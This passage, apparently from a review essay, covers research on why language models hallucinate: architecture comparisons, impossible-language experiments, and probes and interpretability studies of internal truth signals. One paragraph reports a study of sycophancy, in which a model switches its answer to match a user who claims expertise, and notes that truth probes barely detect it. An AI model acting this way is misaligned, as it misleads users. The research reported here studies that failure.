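Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, also blame the transformer, but their argument draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people encounter things as parts of a world in which they live and act. In a transformer, tokens get their significance only from other tokens, so Ackermann and Emanuilov define hallucination as fluent but ungrounded continuation by a system without access to a world. They distinguish failures to grasp what exists from failures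 of reasoning, where a model repeats familiar causal patterns such as "heat melts ice" but goes wrong in novel or counterfactual cases.

On this definition a model's true statements are as ungrounded as its false ones, so the argument, like the bullshit charge, does not predict how often a model will be wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov point out that hallucination appears in every subject and returns after further training. This would happen if the transformer were to blame, but also if any network trained on text behaved this way. Comparing a transformer with a state-space model trained on the same text can separate these explanations, because the state-space model has no more access to the world than the transformer does.

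State-space models may do worse because they compress a text into a fixed-size summary, which could lose information and so cause more errors. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (2024), which compared attention, recurrent and hybrid models on 20 hallucination tasks, raised this possibility.

The best-matched comparison is another experiment by Sadi and colleagues, which used five pairs of base models with 130 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each pair had a transformer from the Pythia family and a state-space model from the Mamba family. Both families were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, split into tokens in the same way.

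The researchers first asked the largest pair 200 questions from SimpleQA. Each model got 3 right, and both gave false answers to 182 of the questions. Removing attention did not eliminate hallucination. But the questions were too hard for either model, and scores this low could hide a difference between them.

A second test used 111 easier facts, such as national capitals and chemical symbols. The researchers asked about each fact on its own, and then after a text containing a false version of it, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The table shows how many facts each model got right without a text, and how often it repeated the falsehood after 31 lines of text.

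| Weights (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia: facts known | Mamba: facts known | Pythia: repeated falsehood | Mamba: repeated falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 5 | 15 | 38.4% | 36.9% |
| 410M / 370M | 41 | 54 | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1B / 790M | 27 | 97 | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 | 105 | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 | 103 | 95.5% | 76.3% |

Sadi and colleagues emphasise the right-hand columns, where the transformer repeated the planted falsehood much more often than Mamba in the four larger pairs. Among facts that both of the largest models had got right, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 occasions and Mamba on 210, so the difference was not just due to Mamba getting more facts right. Mamba could also use information in the texts, at least at the larger sizes. When the text gave the true answer to a question that Mamba-2.8B had got wrong, it usually answered correctly,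 though there were only eight such facts.

However, each text followed two worked examples that instructed the model to answer only from the text. "Sydney" was therefore arguably the right answer under that instruction, which Mamba did not follow. The experiment shows that the two designs give different weight to the text and to information learned in training. Which design is more accurate depends on which of those sources is correct.

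The other columns are more relevant to invented facts. Without a misleading text, Mamba recalled more facts than Pythia in every pair, even though it was the smaller model in three of them. This is only weak evidence that the transformer is worse at recall. The gap was erratic, and at 2.8 billion weights it was only eight facts. The Pythia model with a billion weights recalled fewer facts than the one with 410 million, so the wording of the questions may have affected the scores. The two families also differ in training settings and in parts of the network other than attention.

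Some evidence also suggests that the two designs recall facts in similar ways. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) changed values inside Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B to find where recall happens. In both models, processing at the last token of the subject's name was especially important for recall. The paper speculates that the task of predicting text from beginning to end produces this pattern, whatever the architecture.

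Attention seems to affect how accurately a model uses a text it is given. *Differential Transformer* (2024) changed the attention mechanism to compute two sets of attention weights and subtract one from the other, which is meant to cancel attention to irrelevant words. With about three billion parameters, the modified model made fewer errors than an ordinary transformer in summaries and in answers based on documents that contained the correct facts. This is evidence that architecture contributes to one type of error, but the improved model was still a transformer, and the test did not measure invented facts about matters outside the documents.

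### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models allow a more direct test of LeCun's argument against word-by-word generation. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Many use transformers, so comparing them with ordinary language models tests the effect of generation order more than the effect of attention.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with two ordinary ones. Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are the better-matched pair, because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights. LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B have similar networks but did not start from the same weights. All four are base models. The table gives percentages for short questions about Wikipedia articles and, in the last column, for questions about things that do not exist.

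| Model | Order of writing | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Right, of all questions | Accepted a nonexistent thing as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 18.1 | 89.1 | 9.1 | 94.1 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 27.0 | 92.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 28.7 | 85.9 | 10.3 | 73.4 |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 21.4 | 95.1 | 3.9 | 87.1 |

Dream declined more questions than Qwen and was also wrong more often when it answered, so it did worse on both failures. Generating text in an order other than left to right clearly does not prevent hallucination. It is less clear that diffusion makes hallucination worse, because Dream's extra training changed its weights and may have damaged some of what Qwen knew. Guo and Tan also had the models fill in up to 1,024 tokens at once, which their training had not explicitly prepared them for.

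The diffusion models also had failures of their own. Guo and Tan examined 200 of their hallucinated outputs and found that many broke down into empty or garbled text (60% for LLaDA and 44% for Dream) or switched to an unrelated subject such as coding (38% and 58%). They attribute this partly to a limitation that ordinary models share. Once these diffusion models have filled in a token, they cannot change it, so the rest of the text has to fit around any early mistake. Giving Dream more steps improved its long answers, but LLaDA, which in practice filled in its text mostly from left to right, did not improve. LeCun's argument may therefore be right about the harm of committing to a token too early, but writing out of order is not enough to avoid that harm if the model cannot revise what it has written.

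Results from models that describe pictures are similarly mixed. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often the objects that models mentioned were not in the picture. The rate was 19.6% for Dimple, a diffusion model, substantially worse than for LLaVA-Next, an ordinary model trained on the same data. Dimple's rate fell to 16.2% when the researchers had it write from left to right. Since its weights did not change, the order must have caused some of the errors. But another diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest rate in the comparison, 11.7%.

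Nobody appears to have run a well-matched comparison on models as large as those people now use. It would require training a transformer and a different architecture on the same text with the same settings, then giving both the same post-training. The questions would have to be easy enough for the models to get many of them right, and the scoring would have to count refusals separately from false answers. For now, the small Pythia and Mamba models remain the most direct test of whether the transformer causes invented facts, and they give little sign that it does.

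## Experiments on possible and impossible languages

Experiments can directly test Chomsky and his co-authors' claim that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If the models do, they lack the kind of built-in constraint that would rule out candidate languages in Gold's game, and all limits on what they learn come from their training text.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, cite the "no free lunch" theorems, by which an algorithm that does well on one type of data must do badly on others. Some languages are therefore harder than others for any network to learn. It is still open whether these are the same languages that people find hard, and how much harder they are for networks.

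### What makes a language impossible

In human languages, the rules of grammar refer to phrases and not to positions in a string of words. In "The dogs in the park bark", the verb agrees with "dogs", the head of the subject phrase, although "park" is closer. An impossible rule might count words instead. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, devised one called WordHop. Take the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." WordHop removes the ending from the verb and puts a marker, S for singular, four words later:

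He clean his very messy bookshelf S.

Kallini and colleagues point out that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, and the evidence on whether people can learn such languages is mixed. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, describe two studies of adults. In one, from 1993, neither a man with an extraordinary gift for languages nor a group of ordinary learners could master a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence. In the other, from 2003, German speakers learned altered versions of Italian and Japanese that put the negation marker after the third word. But they responded faster on the natural rules, and only the natural rules engaged Broca's area, a brain area important for language.

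Adults may treat such rules as puzzles to solve, whereas Chomsky's theory is about how children acquire a first language. *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary on this debate, notes that when a language breaks common patterns, children change it drastically in ways that restore them. A fair test of a network should therefore check whether it prefers languages that follow common patterns, not only whether it fails to learn those that don't.

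### The recurrent network behind the claim

In the online version of the essay, the words about "equal facility" linked to Mitchell and Bowers's paper. According to Kallini and colleagues, it was the only experimental work that Chomsky and other linguists who made this claim had cited.

Mitchell and Bowers trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. They also trained it on three altered versions of the text. In each version, a sentence ran normally up to a marker at a random point. After the marker, the first version reversed the remaining words, the second repeated a random word 23 times before going on, and the third replaced each remaining word using a fixed, scrambled dictionary.

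They then tested how often the network chose the right verb form, singular or plural. Guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 79.3% of the time on ordinary English, 79.3% with reversal, 73.2% with repetition and 75.6% with the scrambled dictionary. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This is narrow evidence for a claim about ChatGPT, because the network was not a transformer and subject-verb agreement is a small part of grammar. The experiment used only a handful of training runs, and the standard error for the repetition version was 4.6 points, so it could easily have missed a real drop of six points. The result for reversal is more persuasive because the two averages were identical.

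### GPT-2 on altered English

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 120 million weights, on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to resemble what a child hears. They made a dozen altered versions of the text and trained five models from scratch on each. To measure learning they used perplexity, which converts the average penalty from pretraining into a more intuitive number:

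perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

GPT-2 had a higher perplexity on every altered language than on the matching version of English. It did worst on sentences whose tokens were in random order. It did next worst on fixed shuffles, which scramble all sentences of the same length in the same way, and then on shuffles within windows of three, five or ten tokens. Its perplexity on reversed sentences and on WordHop was only slightly higher than on English.

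The random shuffle is poor evidence of a preference, because even a perfect learner would do worse on it. Ten different words can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If only one order makes sense, shuffling adds ln(3,628,800), or about 15.1, to the lowest possible penalty for the sentence. That is about 1.5 per word, which multiplies perplexity by 4.5. Reversing a sentence adds nothing to the lowest possible penalty, because the sentence's probability is the same whether we calculate it from the first word to the last or from the last to the first. Nor does any other change that a fixed rule can undo. The relevant gaps are therefore those between English and these reversible languages, because they reflect how the network learns or how much text it had.

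Kallini and colleagues examined WordHop further because it is the closest of these languages to a rule linguists call impossible. GPT-2 predicted the marker better when it came straight after the verb than when it came four words later. It also predicted the marker better when the rule counted four tokens instead of four words. People would be unlikely to find the token rule easier, since it can put the marker inside a word, as in "He clean his very messy books S helf."

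They also copied internal values from a sentence with a plural subject into the processing of one with a singular subject, to find where the network represented the subject's number. The models for ordinary and count-based marking carried this information along similar routes, but the model for ordinary marking did so reliably earlier in training. GPT-2 therefore also learned the count-based rules, but more slowly and less well.

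### More languages and conflicting results

In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 12 languages from four families. They trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences, about ten million words in the English version, so that differences in content could not affect the comparison. For 11 of the 12, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its scrambled or reversed variants throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly but not significantly lower perplexity. In French, Italian and Portuguese, several differences that were clear early in training faded later.

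The ranking did not hold across languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. When Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate real from impossible languages by perplexity, it scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

They also tried orders of words within a noun phrase that no known language uses, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." Surprisingly, perplexity was lower on these reordered languages than on the originals, probably because the altered languages have one strict order, while real English allows exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". In a second test, the models had to choose between the natural and the altered order of a sentence. Models trained on the natural language chose the order they were trained on more reliably than models trained on the two orders that no known language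 uses.

In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) changed single features of word order in English and Japanese to produce combinations that are rare or absent among the world's languages. Models often had more trouble with these than with the originals. But as Bowers and Mitchell point out, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in altering the text might explain some or all of the difference. Implausible also does not mean impossible, since a child might learn such a language without difficulty.

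In October 2025, another experiment on GPT-2 found no overall preference for real languages over altered ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained the model on Wikipedia text in nine languages, 90 million tokens each, and on six altered versions of each language. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). It was easier in eight of the nine languages when the altered version swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two when it reversed whole sentences, and in only two when it exchanged the first and third words, which turns Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" into "Ideas green colorless sleep furiously".

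Counting comparisons this way gives small and large differences equal weight, and swapping two words leaves most of a sentence intact. Still, the experiment contradicts the pattern that Yang and colleagues found for reversal. Ziv and colleagues list several differences in method that might explain this, including splitting text at spaces instead of into word fragments, and using more text and different training settings. They argue that a conclusion about what a network is built to learn should not depend on such choices. They are right that a preference this fragile is much weaker than a built-in constraint.

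All of these experiments rely at least partly on probabilities, and Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether probabilities reveal what a model knows about grammar. They gave eight models, with one billion to 32 billion weights, sets of sentences like these:

| Kind of sentence | Example |
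|---|---|
| Ordinary | John was craving a glass of cold water. |
| Ungrammatical | John was craving a glass of water cold. |
| Odd given how people behave | John was craving a glass of cold tears. |
| Odd in meaning | John was craving a glass of cold laptops. |

The models assigned lower probabilities to the cold-laptop sentences than to the ungrammatical ones, and about the same probabilities to the cold-tears sentences. If probability mainly tracked grammar, the ungrammatical sentences would have had the lowest probabilities. A sentence can be improbable for several reasons, so the early hope that low probability would identify ungrammatical sentences needs qualifying.

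This does not show that models cannot tell "cold water" from "water cold". It also concerns impossible sentences in a language that a model has already learned, while the essay's claim is about which languages a model can learn. The comparisons of whole languages partly avoid the problem, since an alteration that a rule can undo preserves the meaning. But Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, question how much can be concluded from perplexity and speed of learning alone.

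*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) addressed the "false promise" essay by name and compared GPT-2 small with an LSTM. One impossible language reversed every sentence, and the other placed the negation according to whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. GPT-2 learned English best overall. Its penalty on reversed text was up to 2.25 times as high as on English, but on BabyLM its penalty for the odd-even rule was slightly lower than on English (0.97 times). The LSTM's results differed little between the languages, much as Mitchell and Bowers had found.

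If this contrast held up, it would suggest that a network's design affects which languages it learns more easily, and that the transformer is slightly more human-like in this respect than its predecessor. But Wang and Ma trained each network only once on each language, and they found a large gap for reversed text, whereas most other experiments found small gaps or none.

### Larger models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on models with up to 14 billion weights. The table gives the percentage by which perplexity was higher on each altered language than on the matching version of English.

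| Alteration | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| Reversal after a marker | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Reversal of the whole sentence | 1.1 | −0.5 | not given |
| Verb marker four words late (WordHop) | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |

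The gaps shrink as the models grow, except for the random shuffle, which has no rule to learn. The WordHop gap falls from about a third to almost nothing. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on grammar and more on meaning, and that their results agree with the linguists' theoretical claims. Chomsky had predicted something similar when he told Marcus that better models would also do better on impossible languages.

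The large models had a head start, however. Llama and Qwen had learned from 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered sentences. They had probably seen many of the original sentences, since BabyLM includes old books, film subtitles and an encyclopedia. A person who knows English well can similarly learn to read it backwards. Training a large network from scratch on an impossible language would show what it can learn without that help, but it would be very expensive.

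### Distance between words, or structure?

The results in the table suggest that a language is hard for these networks when it separates words that are normally close together. Reversing a whole sentence keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, and it had little effect on GPT-2. Putting the even-numbered tokens first moves neighbouring tokens about half a sentence apart, and GPT-2's perplexity rose by 30%. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) likewise observes that the hardest languages in these experiments are those that disturb local patterns.

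Kallini and colleagues therefore attribute GPT-2's preference to "information locality", the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. They think that training a network to predict the next token pushes it to rely on nearby words. If they are right, the bias comes from the training objective, not from the design of the network. Human languages also keep related words close, perhaps because people process speech as it arrives. Networks and people therefore share this bias, but it differs from the constraint Chomsky had in mind, under which grammar depends on phrases.

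Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, argues that the WordHop experiment cannot separate the two. In the control language the marker stands right next to the verb, and in WordHop it stands four words away. GPT-2 might dislike WordHop because the rule counts, or merely because of the distance. A fairer control would also put the marker far from the verb, but at a place defined by a phrase. Compare:

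- Counting rule: He clean the very messy old S bookshelf.
- Phrase rule: He clean the very messy old bookshelf S.

If GPT-2 learns the phrase rule more easily when the average distance is the same, it has the kind of preference that Chomsky's theory attributes to children. As Leivada and colleagues note, Hunter's objection leaves open whether GPT-2 has this preference.

Some linguists go further and reject the shuffled languages. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that randomly shuffled text has no structure and so is not a language of any kind, and that the remaining differences may be due to computational complexity. Bowers and Mitchell make a similar point about the fixed shuffles, where five-token sentences follow one arbitrary order and six-token sentences follow another, so the network has to learn dozens of small languages at once. Both papers also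 cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which models did equally well on scientific text written forwards and backwards.

### Language models as theories of human language

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models had undermined Chomsky's approach by learning grammar from statistical relations between words. Leivada and colleagues reply that David Adger, one of the linguists Piantadosi was answering, had made a claim about how humans learn, not machines. Impossible languages matter because a theory of human language has to explain why people speak the languages they do and not others. If a network learns WordHop as easily as English, that may show that grammar is learnable from text, but it cannot explain why no community speaks WordHop.

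Bowers and Mitchell conclude that learning even some impossible languages rules out language models as models of human learning, and that failing to learn others proves little because every learner fails on something. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who also co-authored the paper by Kallini and colleagues, disagree in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. They object that Bowers and Mitchell report only two languages as harder than English in the Kallini experiment, when all of them were. Bowers and Mitchell had acknowledged that the others were learned "almost as easily", so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a small gap matters.

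Futrell and Mahowald argue more broadly that a constraint on learning can be a soft preference, like a prior probability in statistics, that makes some rules slower to learn without excluding any. They add that the German speakers in the 2003 experiment learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real one. If learning an impossible rule disqualified a learner as a model of human language, those people would be disqualified too. Futrell and Mahowald do not claim that networks share all human biases or that models should replace linguistic theory.

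This is a good answer to Bowers and Mitchell's strict test, but it leaves much of what Chomsky asked for unmet. His theory is supposed to explain why certain rules never occur in any language, and a preference that varies with the tokeniser and shrinks in larger models seems too weak to do that. Small preferences could still shape languages if they accumulated over many generations of learners, as Ziv and colleagues acknowledge. However, the essay's claim that the programs learn both kinds of language with equal ease is false of GPT-2 small for most shuffled languages, though it is closer to true for reversed text.

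Developers may be able to strengthen the preference for possible languages without changing the network's design. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a transformer an initial training stage, meant to favour human-like structure, before it learned natural language. Reversed text became harder for it relative to English, as intended. But in another test, the impossible language remained easier than English under every condition.

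### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The essay's test sentence, "John is too stubborn to talk to", concerns grammar within English. Adding "Bill" at the end makes John the one who will not talk. Chomsky and his co-authors thought a program might read both versions that way, by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where John does the eating in both. To avoid the error, a reader has to understand that John is also the object of the final "to" in the version without "Bill".

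Aaronson's one successful trial with ChatGPT counts against the essay's guess, but linguists have discussed this sentence since the 1980s, so the answer may have been in the model's training data. A better test would use many new sentences of the same form, such as "The clerk is too busy to complain to", and pair each with one that names a listener. For each sentence, the model would have to say who is refusing or unable to do what. A model that relied on the analogy with "John ate" would give the same answer for both sentences in a pair.

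Futrell and Mahowald report an informal trial of a harder question from another group of critics. In the prompt, "glart" can mean a group of alien creatures or the act of pleasing, and the model has to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had intended, adding that the answer might change if the new verb arranged its subject and object differently from the English "please". Futrell and Mahowald caution against judging models by one-off prompts, and they doubt that many people could answer this one. But the sentence and the word are both invented, so memory of textbook examples cannot easily explain the model's success.

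### From grammar to truth

Even a strong bias towards human grammar would not help a network distinguish true statements from false ones. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" have the same structure, so no rule about phrases or word positions separates them. Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate would also apply unchanged to a network that could learn only human languages. A lack of preference among grammars does not stop a network from learning which statements are true, just as it did not stop Mitchell and Bowers's LSTM from learning the right verb forms in languages that no human speaks.

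Leivada and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment, published by Kauf and colleagues in 2024. Models tended to give a higher probability to possible events, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", than to impossible ones, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". They favored the likelier event less consistently when both were possible, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. So models do distinguish to some extent between what could and could not be the case, an ability the essay said they lacked. But most hallucinations, such as a wrong date of birth or an invented court case, describe things that could easily have been true.

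## Evidence from inside the network on truth and knowledge

When a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its network may contain no signal that distinguishes this sentence from a true one, or the model may write the falsehood despite having such a signal. Only new information can help in the first case, but in the second the network already has what it needs to abstain or answer correctly, and developers have to make that information affect the output. Manning hinted at the second case when he said that ChatGPT can often identify statements it had made up. Researchers have since looked for the signal directly by measuring what happens inside networks as they process text.

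### How a probe works

For every token of a text, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each. To look for a mark of truth, researchers give the model many statements that they have labelled true or false, record the activations at the last token, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a linear probe:

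p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns without changing the network. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose there were only two activations, with h − μ = (1.5, 0.5) and w = (2, −1). The sum is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is 0.92, so the probe gives the statement a 92% chance of being true. The list w defines a "truth direction", and statements further along it get a higher probability.

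The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines as the probability that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain information that correlates with truth. It doesn't show that the rest of the network uses that information, or that the information is about truth rather than something that often accompanies it, such as a short answer or a famous subject.

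### Early findings

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic began with outputs rather than activations. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they showed a model one of its own answers and measured the probability it gave to "True" as the next token. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The models estimated their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) surveys this literature and reports that the trained predictions were worse on unfamiliar tasks but still fairly good.

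Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, probed activations for simple true sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones of the same form. They found directions in the activations that separated the true sentences from the false ones, and a direction learned from one topic often worked on others. Chatbots rarely write such simple sentences, however, and Servedio (2025) objects that studies of this kind often rely on artificial statements.

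In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied answers that models had written themselves. A linear probe detected errors better than existing methods when it used the activations at the exact words that gave the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), describes a more telling test, in which Mistral-7B-Instruct answered each question repeatedly and a probe chose one of the answers. On trivia, the probe's choices were right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's default answer and 67% for its most frequent one. On maths, the figures were 70%, 55% and 57%.

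The probe helped most where the model's answers varied. On trivia questions where the model gave the right answer sometimes and various wrong ones at other times, its usual answer was right 23% of the time and the probe's choice 56%. On questions that the model tended to decline, the figures were 6% and 28%. The network therefore held some right answers when the model would have given a wrong answer or none. *Inside-Out* (2025) found extreme cases where a probe ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones, but the model almost never wrote it, even in very large samples.

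### Whether probes carry over to new subjects

A probe that measured truth itself should work on subjects it was not trained on. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of questions, using Qwen2.5-7B as their main model. Probes trained on any one of three sets of general factual questions also worked on the other two, but not on biology or mathematics. The probes' weights also pointed in largely unrelated directions.

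Probes can also fail on negated sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on sentences like the one about Paris was almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones in layers 4 to 10. A probe that had learned only whether a city and a country belong together would do the same. In the middle layers the probe handled both kinds of sentence, so some earlier failures may have come from looking in the wrong layer. Even so, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that several kinds of probe got worse when researchers changed only how they presented a statement.

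Other results are more encouraging. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

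However, probes trained on ordinary truths failed to detect sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user seems to want. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, the probes detected it barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Post-training seems to contribute to this failure, because in a related test probes scored 0.74 on the base model and 0.62 on the assistant made from it, which has the same architecture.

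Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all these kinds of truth and lying together, and it did well on every one of them. Azizian and colleagues found that training on a mixture of subjects did not solve the problem. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ying and colleagues tested their probe only on kinds it had been trained on, whereas Azizian and colleagues left the test subject out of the mixture. When they put it back in, the mixed probe did almost as well as a specialised one. So a single direction can fit many subjects when all of them are in the training data, but it may not fit a new one.

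Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove the shortcuts that probes learn. If wrong answers tend to be longer, for example, an ordinary probe can score well by measuring length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the label fitted. Because right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each label, length could not predict whether the label fitted. After training on one trivia set, their probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which covers more obscure subjects. They beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons. The probes did transfer, but only weakly, since a score of 0.57 means that a probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one only 57 times in 100. These probes were small neural networks, and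 linear ones did worse in most of the tests. The models had only two or three billion weights, and all three sets consisted of factual questions.

### Truth, or the recall of something familiar

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this mixed record in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* When asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model with no information about her may guess Portland. A model that writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago makes a different kind of error, because his name and that city often occur together in its training text. They argue that, inside the network, the second kind of error looks much like correct recall because both draw on a strong learned association.

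Cheang and colleagues divided a model's errors into errors of association and unsupported guesses by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as one of association if it depended on the name at least as much as the average correct answer did, and as an unsupported guess otherwise. Of 12,293 prompts, LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly, made 1,406 errors of association and produced 7,381 unsupported guesses. Detection methods separated the guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for errors of association was only 0.48 to 0.69. After the researchers trained the model to decline, it did so for 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the errors of association.

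This evidence suggests that the signal mostly tracks whether the network is recalling something, which falls between a concern for truth and the indifference to it that Frankfurt described. The signal is also least useful for popular subjects, where many people will rely on it. Errors of association made up about 1% of responses on the least popular subjects but 14% of responses on the most popular, or roughly three in ten of all errors on the most popular subjects.

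Some of what probes detect may be the difficulty of the question rather than anything specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether one model would answer correctly from the activations of another model reading the same question. In most cases this worked about as well as using the model's own activations. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that recognises hard questions does well on either model. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection* found that activations added little across questions once it allowed for difficulty, though they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

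The gain over simpler warning signs can also be small. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined activations with information from the output, which raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. Gains of this size may be useful in an error detector, but they are modest evidence of a hidden store of truth.

### A pathway that declines by default

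Probes show that a network contains information, but not how the network uses it. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers tried to follow the steps between a question and an answer in one of its chatbots, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the activations down into "features", patterns that appear with a recognisable kind of content, such as sport or unfamiliar names. They traced how features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced the next word, then artificially changed some features to check their account.

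One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no information about a person of that name, and it apologised. The word "sport" had activated features that favoured naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

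In the question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, so the model wrote "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated these "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model stopped declining to answer and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical", which suggests uncertainty.

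Both failures can therefore come from one mechanism. The model over-generates when the familiarity signal is too strong for what the network can recall, and under-generates when the signal is so weak that the model declines a question it could have answered.

The researchers also observed the first failure without inducing it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it responded that it could not confidently name one. In the Karpathy case, some of the "known" features were weakly active, and weakening them considerably made the model decline to answer. Apparently his name activated these features, which suppressed the model's default of declining, and the model then had to produce a plausible title. This pathway seems not to distinguish recognising a person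 from remembering a particular fact about them.

This is a detailed account of a few prompts in one model. Contrary to expectation, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than those features normally vary, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

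### Whether familiarity really controls the answer

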